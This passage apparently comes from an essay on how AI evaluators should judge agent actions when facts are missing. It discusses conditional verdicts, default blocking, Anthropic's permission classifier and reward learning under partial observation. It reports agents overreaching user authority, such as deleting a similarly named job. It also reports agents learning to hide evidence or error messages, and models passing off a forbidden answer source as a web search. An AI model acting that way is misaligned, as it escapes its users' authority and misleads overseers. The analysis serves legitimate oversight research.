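A single answer is still necessary when the decision is whether to send an email, or when a duty such as medical confidentiality determines the answer regardless of what most people think. Builders can also let raters mark more than one verdict as reasonable.

Preserving the spread of annotators' labels does not explain why they disagree. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that split labels often mean a text has several plausible readings, and that systems should detect this ambiguity. The natural next step for an evaluator is to state the verdict that follows from each reading.

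### Conditional verdicts

*What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (Rao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) provides the largest collection of material for such verdicts. Its dataset, δ-Rules-of-Thumb, pairs everyday actions with contexts that make them more or less acceptable, and gives a reason for each. Setting a fire is more acceptable at a barbecue and less acceptable for revenge. Setting one in a field of dry grass is also less acceptable, because the fire is likely to spread out of control.

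Rao and colleagues started with 60,000 actions from an existing collection of social norms. GPT-3 wrote two contexts in each direction for each action, along with the reasons. Many were poor, so the researchers trained a "critic" model on crowdworkers' quality judgments and used it to filter them, leaving 85,000 examples. They trained a much smaller model on these and had it write ten contexts in each direction for new actions. The critic filtered the results again, and another model removed repetition by dropping one of any two contexts that implied each other. The researchers then trained the small model on its own filtered output. After a second round, they applied a stricter quality threshold and built the final dataset.

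The dataset has about 115,000 actions (the paper's conclusion says 116,000), 578,000 contexts and as many reasons, or 1.2 million entries in all. In a sample of 1,000, human checkers considered 98.5% of the reasons valid but only 85.9% of the contexts. When the final model was given new actions, people judged only 71% of its first suggestions valid. An evaluator that makes up conditions as it goes would also need to filter out invalid ones.

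Rao and colleagues describe three kinds of bad context, all of which could appear in a verdict on the email. Some are trivial, such as staying up all night "while in a relationship". Some are far-fetched, such as a chess team made up of people convicted of serious crimes. Others push the judgment the wrong way. When asked what would make offering people money worse, the model produced a context in which the recipient was in financial difficulty. The researchers also found signs of a Western bias. When they asked what would make a lack of free speech worse, the top answer was a workplace setting for Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, but the model gave different answers for China, India and Russia.

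A more basic limit is that the dataset's contexts only have to make an action better or worse, while a condition in a verdict has to reverse the verdict. The dataset can suggest candidates for a list of decisive facts, but paired labelling is still needed to show which of them change the verdict.

Later evaluations mostly supply the conditions to the evaluator. Malaviya and colleagues gave evaluators answers to follow-up questions, and Libert and colleagues added facts that settled a dilemma. Neither group asked the evaluator to name the condition. Kilov and colleagues came closer by asking models what further information could matter, but they did not ask what verdict each answer would lead to.

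### A good and a bad verdict on the email

A good conditional verdict on the message to Daniel might read: "If she told the agent whether to give Daniel the reason, follow that. If she did not, the message is acceptable if he is her husband and wrong if he is her manager, who needs the date but not the reason." This verdict depends on two facts that her messages and a current contact card could settle, and it gives a result for each answer. If Daniel is her brother, the verdict does not apply and the case is still open.

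"It depends on their relationship and the context" is a bad conditional verdict because it sounds careful but can never be wrong. "Acceptable if Daniel has a right to know" is no better, because it only repeats the question. "Acceptable if Daniel has her best interests at heart" names a condition, but nobody can check it before the email goes out, and probably not afterwards.

A simple test is to give two people the verdict and the newly learned fact, but not the email, and ask what follows. If they learn that Daniel is her manager and that she gave no instruction, both will answer "wrong" from the good verdict. The builder can then compare that answer with the judgment of people who saw the email and knew the same facts. The verdict "it depends on their relationship" leaves the two people to decide for themselves, so the builder should count it as an abstention. The best-interests verdict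 fails before the two people are asked anything, because there is no fact to give them.

The builder should also add the missing fact to the record and run the evaluator again. If its first verdict was "wrong if he is her manager" and it approves the message once the record shows that he is, the condition it gave did not describe how it judges. Adding an irrelevant detail should not change the verdict, but *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that such details can shift models' moral judgments by more than 30%.

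The evaluator's stated reason needs to be tested separately from its verdict. Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared people and models on 500 moral judgments and found that models often reached the majority's verdict but weighed grounds such as harm, respect and promise-keeping differently. If the evaluator objects because a manager does not need the reason for an absence, the builder can change the case so that the manager does need it, perhaps to arrange lighter duties after an operation. If the evaluator still objects just as strongly, it may be reacting to the word "manager".

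Conditional verdicts can also carry probabilities, such as "10% likely to be wrong if he is her husband, 80% if he is her manager." Once someone finds out who Daniel is, the Brier score applies to the matching figure and the other is ignored. This form also transfers better between settings. If 30% of such recipients are managers, the two figures combine to 31%. In a company's internal mail, where 90% might be managers, they combine to 73%, although the evaluator's moral judgment has not changed. If the evaluator had given only the 31% figure, it would be badly wrong there, and nobody could tell how to correct it.

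### Losing the hedge downstream

A hedged verdict is useful only if the program that receives it keeps the hedge. A program that decides whether to send an email by searching the verdict for the word "acceptable" will find it in "acceptable if he is her husband" and send the email without checking the condition. The evaluator should therefore return the open question, the possible answers and the verdict for each in separate fields, with an overall status of "unresolved" that the email program cannot treat as a pass.

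Rounding can also make the scoring less informative. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out that a score based on a cutoff cannot distinguish between forecasts on the same side of it. If a developer turns every probability below 0.5 into "acceptable" and then measures accuracy, an evaluator that reports 1% for the email scores the same as one that reports 30%. Over many rounds of development, the probabilities could drift towards false certainty without lowering the score. The developer has to score the probabilities before applying the cutoff, and keep them in the log for anyone who later needs to know how doubtful the verdict was.

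## Setting a default for cases that must be decided at once

Sometimes an evaluator cannot wait for the missing fact. Suppose the appointment is tomorrow morning, the woman is on a plane, and nobody else knows who Daniel is. The email program must still send the message or hold it, and the default rule determines which.

An evaluator that controls whether actions go ahead has a default rule even if nobody wrote one, because when it gives no answer, the action still either goes ahead or doesn't. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code denies an action when it cannot read the classifier's response.

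Blocking by default can make an evaluator look better than it is. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 scenarios, each with one action in four contexts, two that permit it and two that forbid it. For example, an agent may pay a refund while it has delegated authority to do so, but not after someone withdraws that authority. In one run, a small model had to write a structured report on each of 160 test cases. None of the 80 forbidden actions went through, but the model had correctly denied only 22 of them. In the other 58 cases, the software could not read the report and blocked the action by default. Only 10 of the 80 permitted actions went through.

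When the researchers forced the model to follow the required format, it approved 71 of the permitted actions and still none of the forbidden ones, although it approved up to six forbidden actions in later runs. A builder should therefore count actions blocked by default separately from actions the model condemned.

### Who bears the burden of proof

In law, the burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence runs out. A default rule does the same for an agent's actions. If a false clearance costs a, a false condemnation costs b and no reviewer is available, the evaluator should clear an action when its probability p of being wrong satisfies

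p < b/(a + b)

With the earlier penalties of 10 and 4, the limit is about 29%, just below the 30% chance that the message to Daniel was wrong. But if holding the message means nobody drives the woman to the hospital, the penalty for a false condemnation might rise from 4 to 8. The limit would then be about 44%, and the message should go out.

Blocking is therefore not always the cautious choice, and different actions can have different defaults. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the user's project without consulting the classifier. Anthropic explains that users can review these edits through version control, which keeps earlier copies. Most commands and web requests go to the classifier, which starts by presuming that an action should be blocked.

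### Presuming no permission

The classifier treats what the user asked for as authorised, and everything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier's rules would block the deletion because the job might belong to somebody else.

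The best argument for this presumption is that it replaces a question the classifier cannot settle from the record with whether the user asked for something. The classifier can usually check that, because it sees the user's messages and standing instructions. One of its rules, which comes close to Daniel's case, blocks messages that give other people sensitive details unless the user's own message authorised those details for that recipient.

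Under a similar rule for email, "Tell Daniel about tomorrow and what it's for" would be enough, but "keep on top of the inbox" would not, because it mentions neither Daniel nor the reason for the appointment. The evaluator would not need to know who Daniel is in either case. The drawback is that without an explicit instruction, a husband would have to wait for the news just as a manager would.

Anthropic also tested different inputs to the classifier. Adding the agent's explanations and the results of its commands made the classifier worse at judging overreach. With only the commands, it missed the least overreach but blocked actions that users had plainly requested, so the user's messages matter most for recognising permission.

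Users can also forbid actions. If a user says "don't push", the classifier blocks uploads of code until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent believes a condition for lifting it has been met. However, the classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, so the restriction can be lost when the program shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a permanent rule for anything that must never happen.

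General requests do not count as explicit permission. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" does not authorise overwriting a branch's history, but "force-push this branch" does. Some rules, such as the one against sending secrets outside, apply even if the user explicitly asks to break them.

The classifier also has defaults for particular facts about the user's systems.

| What the classifier does not know | What it assumes |
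|---|---|
| Whether an outside service belongs to the user's organisation | It does not |
| Whether a server is sensitive | It is, if its name contains "prod" or "production" |
| Whether a code repository is public | It is private, unless its host and name suggest otherwise |

Whether an assumption is cautious depends on the action. Treating a repository as private protects its contents when the agent wants to copy them elsewhere, but it also makes the repository look like a suitable place to put confidential material. Similarly, assuming that Daniel is the manager is cautious when the email contains medical news, but it is careless if the email contains a confidential work document. So a builder has to set the assumption separately for each type of action.

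### How well the presumption works

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real ones that Claude Code attempted for the company's employees. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The rate of wrongly blocked actions may also be higher than 0.4% for cases like Daniel's, since most of the 10,000 actions were probably routine.

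In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as covering a similar action. Anthropic tried changing the instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

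An email evaluator could make the same mistake with "keep work posted". After finding words that seem to give permission, it should separately check whether they cover this recipient and these details.

The classifier works in two stages, which differ in how they treat doubtful cases. A fast filter, told to err on the side of blocking, stops 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of the overreach. The classifier then reconsiders what the filter stopped, this time reasoning step by step, which produces the final figures of 0.4% and 17%. If π is the share of actions that are overreach, the second stage is worthwhile when

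0.104πa < 0.081(1 − π)b

The left side is the added penalty from extra misses, and the right side is the penalty avoided through fewer needless blocks. With penalties of 10 and 4, the second stage is worthwhile as long as no more than about 24% of actions are overreach. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless block, the limit falls to about one action in 1,300. These limits are rough because the two error rates come from different sets of actions.

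A needless block also does less harm in Claude Code than it might elsewhere. The agent can try a safer route, and the program goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

In the experiment with paid testers, which Anthropic published in August 2026, the classifier blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The classifier stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped six that the classifier allowed. The classifier's performance also stayed steady in long sessions.

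The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This evidence is weaker, because users chose the mode themselves and a model graded the harm. All these figures come from the company that sells the product.

The experiment with the testers mainly measured whether people were paying attention, because the danger was clear from the text of the command. It doesn't show that an evaluator would do better than the woman on the message to Daniel, which looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know who he is. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that risky actions may get through when the user's intention is ambiguous or context is missing.

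Requiring a second evaluator to approve each action may do more harm than good. Jing and colleagues tested this on 1,215 requests from public examples of access rules. A single model wrongly approved one request and correctly approved 757 of the 767 lawful ones. Adding a second model prevented the wrong approval but blocked another 171 lawful requests. The second model would be worthwhile only if a wrong approval were more than 171 times as bad as a wrong denial.

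### One verdict for every case with the same record

An evaluator can consider what would happen if it gave the same verdict in every case that looks like this one, instead of looking for this user's permission. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, suggests this for requests from users. It asks the model to imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and to find the best response to all of them.

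One example is a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when combined. Most people who ask are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so the model should answer. It should be more hesitant if someone asks for detailed instructions for making such a gas. Some tasks are so dangerous that the model should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the help. It can help with other tasks even if most senders mean harm, because the help would let them do little damage.

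If a share q of the senders would cause harm H and each of the others would gain a benefit B, refusing is better when

qH > (1 − q)B

At one sender in 1,000, the harm has to be at least 999 times the benefit to justify refusing everyone.

This reasoning suits an evaluator, which has to give cases with identical records the same verdict anyway. The expected costs calculated earlier for the email already work this way, since they are averages over every case with the same record.

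Thinking about the whole group also affects how the evaluator should describe a block. Askell and colleagues want the model to decline without judging a particular user who is probably honest. Likewise, an evaluator that blocks the message could report that the record does not show who Daniel is, without accusing the agent of breaching privacy.

The main difficulty is that once people know the rule, different people may send the same request. The blog post *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* raises this objection using the example of users who say they are nurses to get medical information. If the claim works, other people will learn to make it. The post concludes that the model can trust such claims in the long run only if they are hard to fake, and that the model's rule should work even when users know it.

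Suppose 1,000 agents say that the recipient is the user's husband, and 950 of them are right. If other agents learn that this claim gets messages through, another 950 may start to make it falsely. About half of the claims are then false, and a rule that assumes only 5% are false does badly. A builder should therefore imagine the cases that will arrive once agents have adapted to the rule.

Askell and colleagues partly answer this by letting the model give people the benefit of the doubt about claims it can't verify. They also let it decline a task that would be too harmful if the claim were false, even when this particular person is honest. They add that someone who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility for what follows.

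This reply limits the damage from copied claims, but honest people lose out when the stakes are high, much as they do under a presumption of no permission. Responsibility also deters an agent less than it deters a person, who might be punished. Under the constitution, Claude need not act as the last line of defence, but an evaluator may be the last check on an email that can't be recalled once it is sent.

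### A standard that does not need the missing fact

An evaluator can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a standard that gives the same answer whatever the missing fact is. OpenAI did something similar when it stopped training its models mainly to judge users' intentions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows why. An earlier model, o3, answered a technical question about igniting a firework compound from a distance, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

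The newer method, called safe completion, grades the answer itself. In reinforcement learning, each answer earns a reward of

r = h × s

Here, s measures how well the answer follows the safety policy and h measures how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. A seriously unsafe answer scores zero, however helpful it is. An answer can be helpful by doing the task or by offering a good alternative, so the scoring favors answers that do more than refuse.

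Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, one using safe completion and the other refusal training. The safe-completion model gave safer answers to prompts with an unclear purpose. Human reviewers also compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

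Intention still matters when the user states it. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the policy requires a refusal even if the information would otherwise be allowed. The method is mainly a way to avoid guessing at intentions the user has not stated.

Similarly, the evaluator clears the email x only if it would be acceptable whoever Daniel might plausibly be, that is, if J(x, C + f) is "acceptable" for every plausible answer f. As in the completion test, the full message fails and the message with only the date passes. Sending only the date is therefore a useful default if the email program can remove the reason.

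Making a message vaguer does not necessarily make it safe, however. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of prompts. Each set contained harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of the same task, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous version. When models answered an ambiguous request only in general terms, a grading model judged 58% of the answers unsafe. When they first turned the request into a safer task and helped with that, it judged 19% unsafe.

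Direct answers to the ambiguous requests were unsafe 52% of the time, slightly less often than general answers. This suggests that leaving out the practical details is often not enough to make an answer safe. It does not show that generality makes an answer more dangerous, because the models chose how to answer and may have been vaguest about the riskiest requests. The models were also sensitive to wording. On average, they answered all five versions of an ambiguous prompt safely in only 53% of cases.

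The exact percentages are uncertain. On ambiguous prompts, the grader's harm scores differed from the average human score by 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3. A single person's scores differed from the average of the other people's scores by 0.56 points.

In the email case too, making a message vaguer is different from choosing a safer task. "She has a hospital appointment about something personal" omits the diagnosis, but a manager who reads it still learns about the hospital. "She is away tomorrow morning" has a different purpose, explaining her absence, and can properly go to either man.

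This approach cannot help when only permission separates a right action from a wrong one. Jing and colleagues tested a model that checks only for harmful content, and it allowed all 80 permitted actions but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. An evaluator cannot tell from the content of a refund that the agent has lost the authority to pay it. The builder may still be able to substitute a reversible action, such as moving a file to a holding folder instead of deleting it.

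### Reading silence as bad news

A default rule also affects what evidence the evaluator receives. If the evaluator treats missing evidence as a bad sign, an agent with favorable evidence has a reason to show it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, about sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods.

Suppose equal numbers of agents have written to each of four kinds of recipient. Each agent wants the evaluator to think well of its message and has a contact card that it can show or withhold but cannot alter.

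| What the card says | Chance that the message was acceptable |
|---|---|
| Husband | 90% |
| Brother | 70% |
| Friend at work | 50% |
| Manager | 20% |

If nobody shows a card, the evaluator can only assume the average, 57.5%. Agents that wrote to a husband or a brother do better by showing their cards. The average for the silent agents then falls to 35%, so those that wrote to a friend at work show theirs too. Only the agents that wrote to a manager stay silent, so the evaluator can infer the recipient from their silence.

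The evaluator therefore learns every recipient's role without forcing any agent to reveal it. This is a good reason to place the burden of proof on whoever can provide the evidence most easily. The agent can quickly open a contact card that the evaluator may have no access to.

Claude Code has a similar rule. Its classifier blocks some commands that permanently delete a folder if they identify the folder only by a placeholder whose value the classifier cannot see. Anthropic says the block is lifted when the user names the exact location or the agent repeats the command with the location written out. The agent can usually supply the location at once, so the default causes little delay.

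### When an honest agent has no proof

The argument fails if some honest agents have nothing to show. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) studies this problem in company managers who may have news that affects the share price. Investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, so a manager with bad news can hide it by staying silent.

The same happens if many people do not record their relationships in their contacts. Suppose a share s of the agents that wrote to a husband can prove it, and those that wrote to a manager always stay silent. If w is the share of all messages that were wrong to send, the chance that a message without proof was wrong is

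P(wrong | silence) = w / [w + (1 − w)(1 − s)]

The table uses the earlier figure of 30% for w and the penalty of 4 for a false condemnation. The evaluator clears every message that comes with proof and blocks the rest.

| Honest agents with proof | Chance that a silent case was wrong | Acceptable messages blocked, per 100 cases | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 70 | 2.80 |
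| 60% | 52% | 28 | 1.12 |
| 95% | 90% | 3.5 | 0.14 |
| All | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Asking for proof is useful even when only 60% of honest agents have it, because it cuts the average loss by more than half. But an agent's failure to give proof is then weak evidence of wrongdoing, since almost half of the cases without proof are acceptable. The evaluator can reasonably hold these messages, but it should not conclude that the agents behaved badly.

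Holding messages also burdens some people more than others. A couple who keep their relationship secret from their families may have no contact card labeled "partner", so the evaluator would hold their messages repeatedly. Requiring proof could push people to record things they would rather keep private.

Sometimes an evaluator's design prevents an honest agent from providing evidence for its claims. Claude Code's classifier does not receive the results of commands, so an agent that has just confirmed that a repository is public cannot show the classifier that result. Anthropic notes that the evidence has to come from somewhere the classifier can read, such as the user's message. An evaluator should not penalize an agent for lacking evidence that the evaluator cannot receive.

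The small program suggested earlier for looking up Daniel's card would remove much of the ambiguity if it also reported "no entry" when it found nothing. An agent could then no longer hide a card that says "manager", and an agent with no card would not look as if it were hiding one. If the program reports "no entry", the evaluator can let the date through and hold back the reason until the woman lands.

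## Training an agent on incomplete verdicts

To train an agent on an evaluator's verdicts, a developer converts each verdict to a number, such as +1 for "acceptable" and −1 for "wrong". Training then makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. If the record the evaluator sees has a gap, the agent also learns to do things that score well only because of that gap.

Suppose the evaluator passes any email whose record doesn't show who the recipient is. Sending Daniel the full news earns +1 even when the agent has read a contact card that lists him as "manager", so training makes messages like this more common. If the agent writes part of the record itself, attempts that happen to leave out the card will score better than attempts that mention it. This can happen without the agent planning to deceive anyone.

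### Feedback from someone who sees part of the case

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what this kind of training produces. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of attempts, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the agent learns to score well with the reward model. In their version, the agent sees everything that happens, but the person sees only part of it, such as a log. The person guesses what really happened and tends to choose the attempt with the higher expected value:

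P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β[V(o) − V(o′)]), where V(o) = Σ_s B(s | o) G(s)

Here o and o′ are what the person sees of the two attempts, s is a full course of events, and G(s) is its true value. B(s | o) is the probability the person gives to s after seeing o. The function σ turns the difference in value into a probability, and β measures how reliably the person picks the option that seems better.

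Ordinary training ignores the difference between s and o, so the agent learns to maximise how good its behaviour looks. Let J be the average true value of an agent's behaviour and J_obs its average apparent value. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the person overestimates the agent, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

Lang and colleagues compare the agent that looks best to a human evaluator with the agent that is best. The agent that looks best shows "deceptive inflation" if the evaluator overestimates it more than they overestimate the best agent, and it looks better as a result. It shows "overjustification" if the evaluator underestimates it less than they underestimate the best agent, but it is worse because it gave up something valuable to make a good impression.

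They prove that if the best-looking agent looks better than the best agent but is actually worse, it must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. The best-looking agent has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best agent, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. Its E⁺ must therefore be larger, its E⁻ smaller, or both.

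In examples from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs software and a person judges it from a log. In one example, the assistant can suppress error messages, so a log that doesn't mention a program may mean that the assistant never tried to install it or that it hid a failure. If the person isn't suspicious enough, the assistant learns to hide failures. In another, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log, and a person who is too suspicious of missing entries teaches the assistant to produce long logs that the person would rather not read. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

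An agent would be engaging in deceptive inflation if it left Daniel's card out of the record, and in overjustification if it asked the woman to confirm every message to her own husband only to have something to show the evaluator.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, observed something like deceptive inflation in real models. They trained three small language models to answer questions and rewarded only the result. The models used a forbidden source containing the correct answers in fewer than 1% of cases before training and more than 99% afterwards. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, they passed the result off as an ordinary web search. The paper's figures show the largest model's deception rate falling from 69% to 31% in a role-playing test, which contradicts its claim that training pushed deception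 to nearly 100% in all its tests.

### What the feedback leaves open

A developer who knows what the people giving feedback couldn't see might try to correct for it. This works only up to a point. Suppose a labeller sees the email without the card and thinks there is a 70% chance that Daniel is the husband and a 30% chance that he is the manager. If sending the message is worth +1 for a husband and −3 for a manager, the labeller judges it as worth

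0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−3) = −0.2

Values of −2 for a husband and +4 for a manager also average −0.2. The labeller's feedback on this email fits both pairs, but an agent trained on the second pair would prefer to write to managers.

Lang and colleagues define the ambiguity as the set of changes to the true values that would leave all the feedback the same, and write it as ker B ∩ im Γ. B turns true values into apparent ones, and Γ turns rewards for single moments into values for whole sequences of events. If the set contains only zero, the feedback determines the true values up to an added constant, and that constant doesn't affect how the agent should behave.

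Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four versions of the software examples, with a simulated person whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary training failed in all four, while training that modelled the person's partial view found the best behaviour in three. The remaining failure was due to ambiguity. One of the three successes also involved ambiguity, and they attribute that success to luck. They also show that some values compatible with the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the person's partial view would. When there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

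Nobody could write down a labeller's beliefs about every possible course of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore assume that people think in terms of features, such as "tells a manager medical news". They prove that the ambiguity disappears if the features people believe they see across all observations are varied enough to reconstruct the features of anything that can really happen. This requires people to notice each possible bad feature at least some of the time. In the email example, the developer should include some records that show a manager and others that show a husband. Feedback on those records determines the two values separately, which no amount of feedback on the incomplete record could do.

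Lang and Forré also propose, but have not tested, limiting the reward model's input during training to what the people giving feedback saw. Suppose labellers approved a message without seeing a card that identifies the recipient as a manager. If the reward model's training input includes the card, it will learn that telling managers is fine. If the input leaves out the card, the model learns that labellers approve when the recipient is unknown, and from other cases that they object when the recipient is a manager. Developers can then give it the full inbox when it scores the agent, and it may apply the objection correctly.

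Some facts are missing because they depend on future events, such as whether the manager later passes the woman over for promotion. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes this problem from withheld information and proposes showing evaluators simulated outcomes before they give feedback.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Labellers' feedback may also depend on information that the reward model doesn't receive. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls any such information "hidden context". In its example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but poorer students may miss information they need to afford college.

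The same thing happens if the labellers know who Daniel is but the reward model reads only the email. Sending the note is worth +1 in the 70% of cases where he is the husband and −3 in the 30% where he is the manager. Asking the woman first is worth 0 in both. Labellers prefer sending in 70% of comparisons, so a standard reward model scores sending ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher than asking. An agent trained on those scores will send the note, although sending is worth −0.2 on average, which is less than asking.

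The reward model goes wrong because a comparison records which option won but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary preference learning ranks options by their Borda count, a rule better known from elections:

BC(a) = (1/|A|) Σ_b P(a preferred to b)

The sum runs over A, the set of options. When labellers compare every pair equally often, this ranks the options by how often each beats the others.

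A well-known weakness of the Borda count is that adding a poor option can change which of the others comes first. The table adds two more messages to the example, with invented values. One gives only the date, and the other mentions a hospital appointment "about something personal".

| Option | Value if husband (70%) | Value if manager (30%) | Average value | Comparisons won without the vague message | Comparisons won with it |
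|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything | +1 | −3 | −0.2 | 70% | 70% |
| Send only the date | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 65% | 77% |
| Ask first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15% | 20% |
| Send the vague message | +0.2 | −1 | −0.16 | – | 33% |

Without the vague message, sending everything ranks first, although it has the lowest average value. Adding the vague message to the comparisons moves sending only the date into first place, because that option beats the vague message every time, even though the other three options haven't changed. A developer's choice of which alternatives to show labellers can therefore decide what the agent learns.

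No method of learning from comparisons can fully solve this. If telling the manager were worth −1 instead of −3, labellers would still choose sending over asking 70% of the time, but the average value of sending would rise to +0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which option has the higher average value.

Numerical ratings would reveal how strongly labellers prefer one answer to another, but they would also give the most influence to the people with the most extreme ratings, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. The Borda count can be manipulated too, since labellers can sometimes get their way by misreporting their preferences. When the labellers knew the hidden fact, the best remedy is to add it to the record. The reward model can then learn, for example, one score for husbands and another for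 managers.

### Detecting the conflict

Often the developer doesn't know that labellers were relying on a hidden fact. Siththaranjan and colleagues' "distributional preference learning" is designed to detect this. Instead of one score per option, the reward model predicts a range of scores. In one version, it gives each option a mean μ and a spread σ, and the probability that option a beats option b is

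P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training chooses the means and spreads that best explain the comparisons. A large spread suggests that something outside the record changes how good the option is. The method also produces a figure for the whole dataset, r², which is the share of the variation in scores that the visible information explains.

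The researchers tested the method on comparisons of chatbot answers. People had picked the more helpful answer in half of the data and the less harmful one in the other half, but the reward model received no labels showing which criterion they had used. With one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the two combined. The drop revealed the conflict between the two criteria.

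A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. Another version of the new method did so for 32% of the prompts when it ranked answers by their average score, but for only 13% when it ranked them by a pessimistic score near the bottom of each range. With the pessimistic score, its accuracy at picking helpful answers to ordinary prompts was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. Learning the spread of scores therefore reduced harmful choices only when the model used the spread to rank answers cautiously.

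A cautious score would probably be higher for asking the woman first, because sending everything is sometimes very bad. But the reward model needs varied comparisons to learn this. If labellers only ever choose between sending and asking, the model learns just the 70% figure, which is consistent with many combinations of mean and spread.

The method also treats each case separately. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* that it therefore cannot detect whether the same people lose out every time. If 30% of labellers object to each of five messages, they could be different people each time or one community that objects to all five. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues instead learn a set of reward functions, aiming for each group's values to appear somewhere in the set. Their method goes through the recorded preferences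 in random order and, at each one, discards the candidate reward functions that fail it, unless all the remaining candidates fail. Repeating this with new orders keeps candidates that suit different groups. Such a set could include one reward function for husbands and another for managers, much like a conditional verdict.

### What an abstention should earn

If the evaluator abstains, the developer still has to decide what reward to give the attempt. In the table, an attempt gets +1 if the evaluator clears it, −1 if the evaluator condemns it, and 0 if the agent asks the woman before sending. The last column adds a separate reward of 1 for a complete record.

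| What the agent did | Abstention earns 0 | Abstention earns −1 | Abstention earns −0.25 | −0.25, plus 1 for a complete record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the husband, card in the record | +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Sent when there was no card to find | 0 | −1 | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| Sent to the manager, card in the record | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Sent to the manager, card left out | 0 | −1 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
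| Asked first | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

If an abstention scores 0, an agent that has told the manager gains a full point by leaving the card out, and scores the same as an agent that asked first. If an abstention scores −1, hiding the card gains nothing, but an honest agent with no card to show then scores as low as one that knowingly told a manager. As with default rules, many honest agents may have no proof.

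A value in between solves part of the problem. At −0.25, asking first is better than sending and hiding the card, so the agent has a reason not to send the message. But once it has sent the message, it still gains 0.75 by hiding the card.

Most research on intermediate rewards concerns a different kind of abstention, in which the agent itself answers "I don't know". *TruthRL* (2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The agent kept abstaining at a meaningful rate under this scheme, while a reward with only two values quickly drove abstention almost to zero. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) treats the reward for abstaining as a setting the developer can adjust.

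If an agent earns +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for abstaining, then by Chow's rule it does better to abstain when its chance of being right is below (1 + r)/2. *TIAR* (2026) points out that a reward of 0 therefore sets the threshold at 50%, and instead varies the reward with difficulty, from +1 for questions the agent always gets wrong to −1 for those it always gets right. The email needs a higher threshold because the possible harm is larger. If sending it earns +1 when Daniel is the husband and −3 when he isn't, and asking earns 0, sending is better only if the agent is more than 75% sure that he is.

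### When doubt turns into refusal

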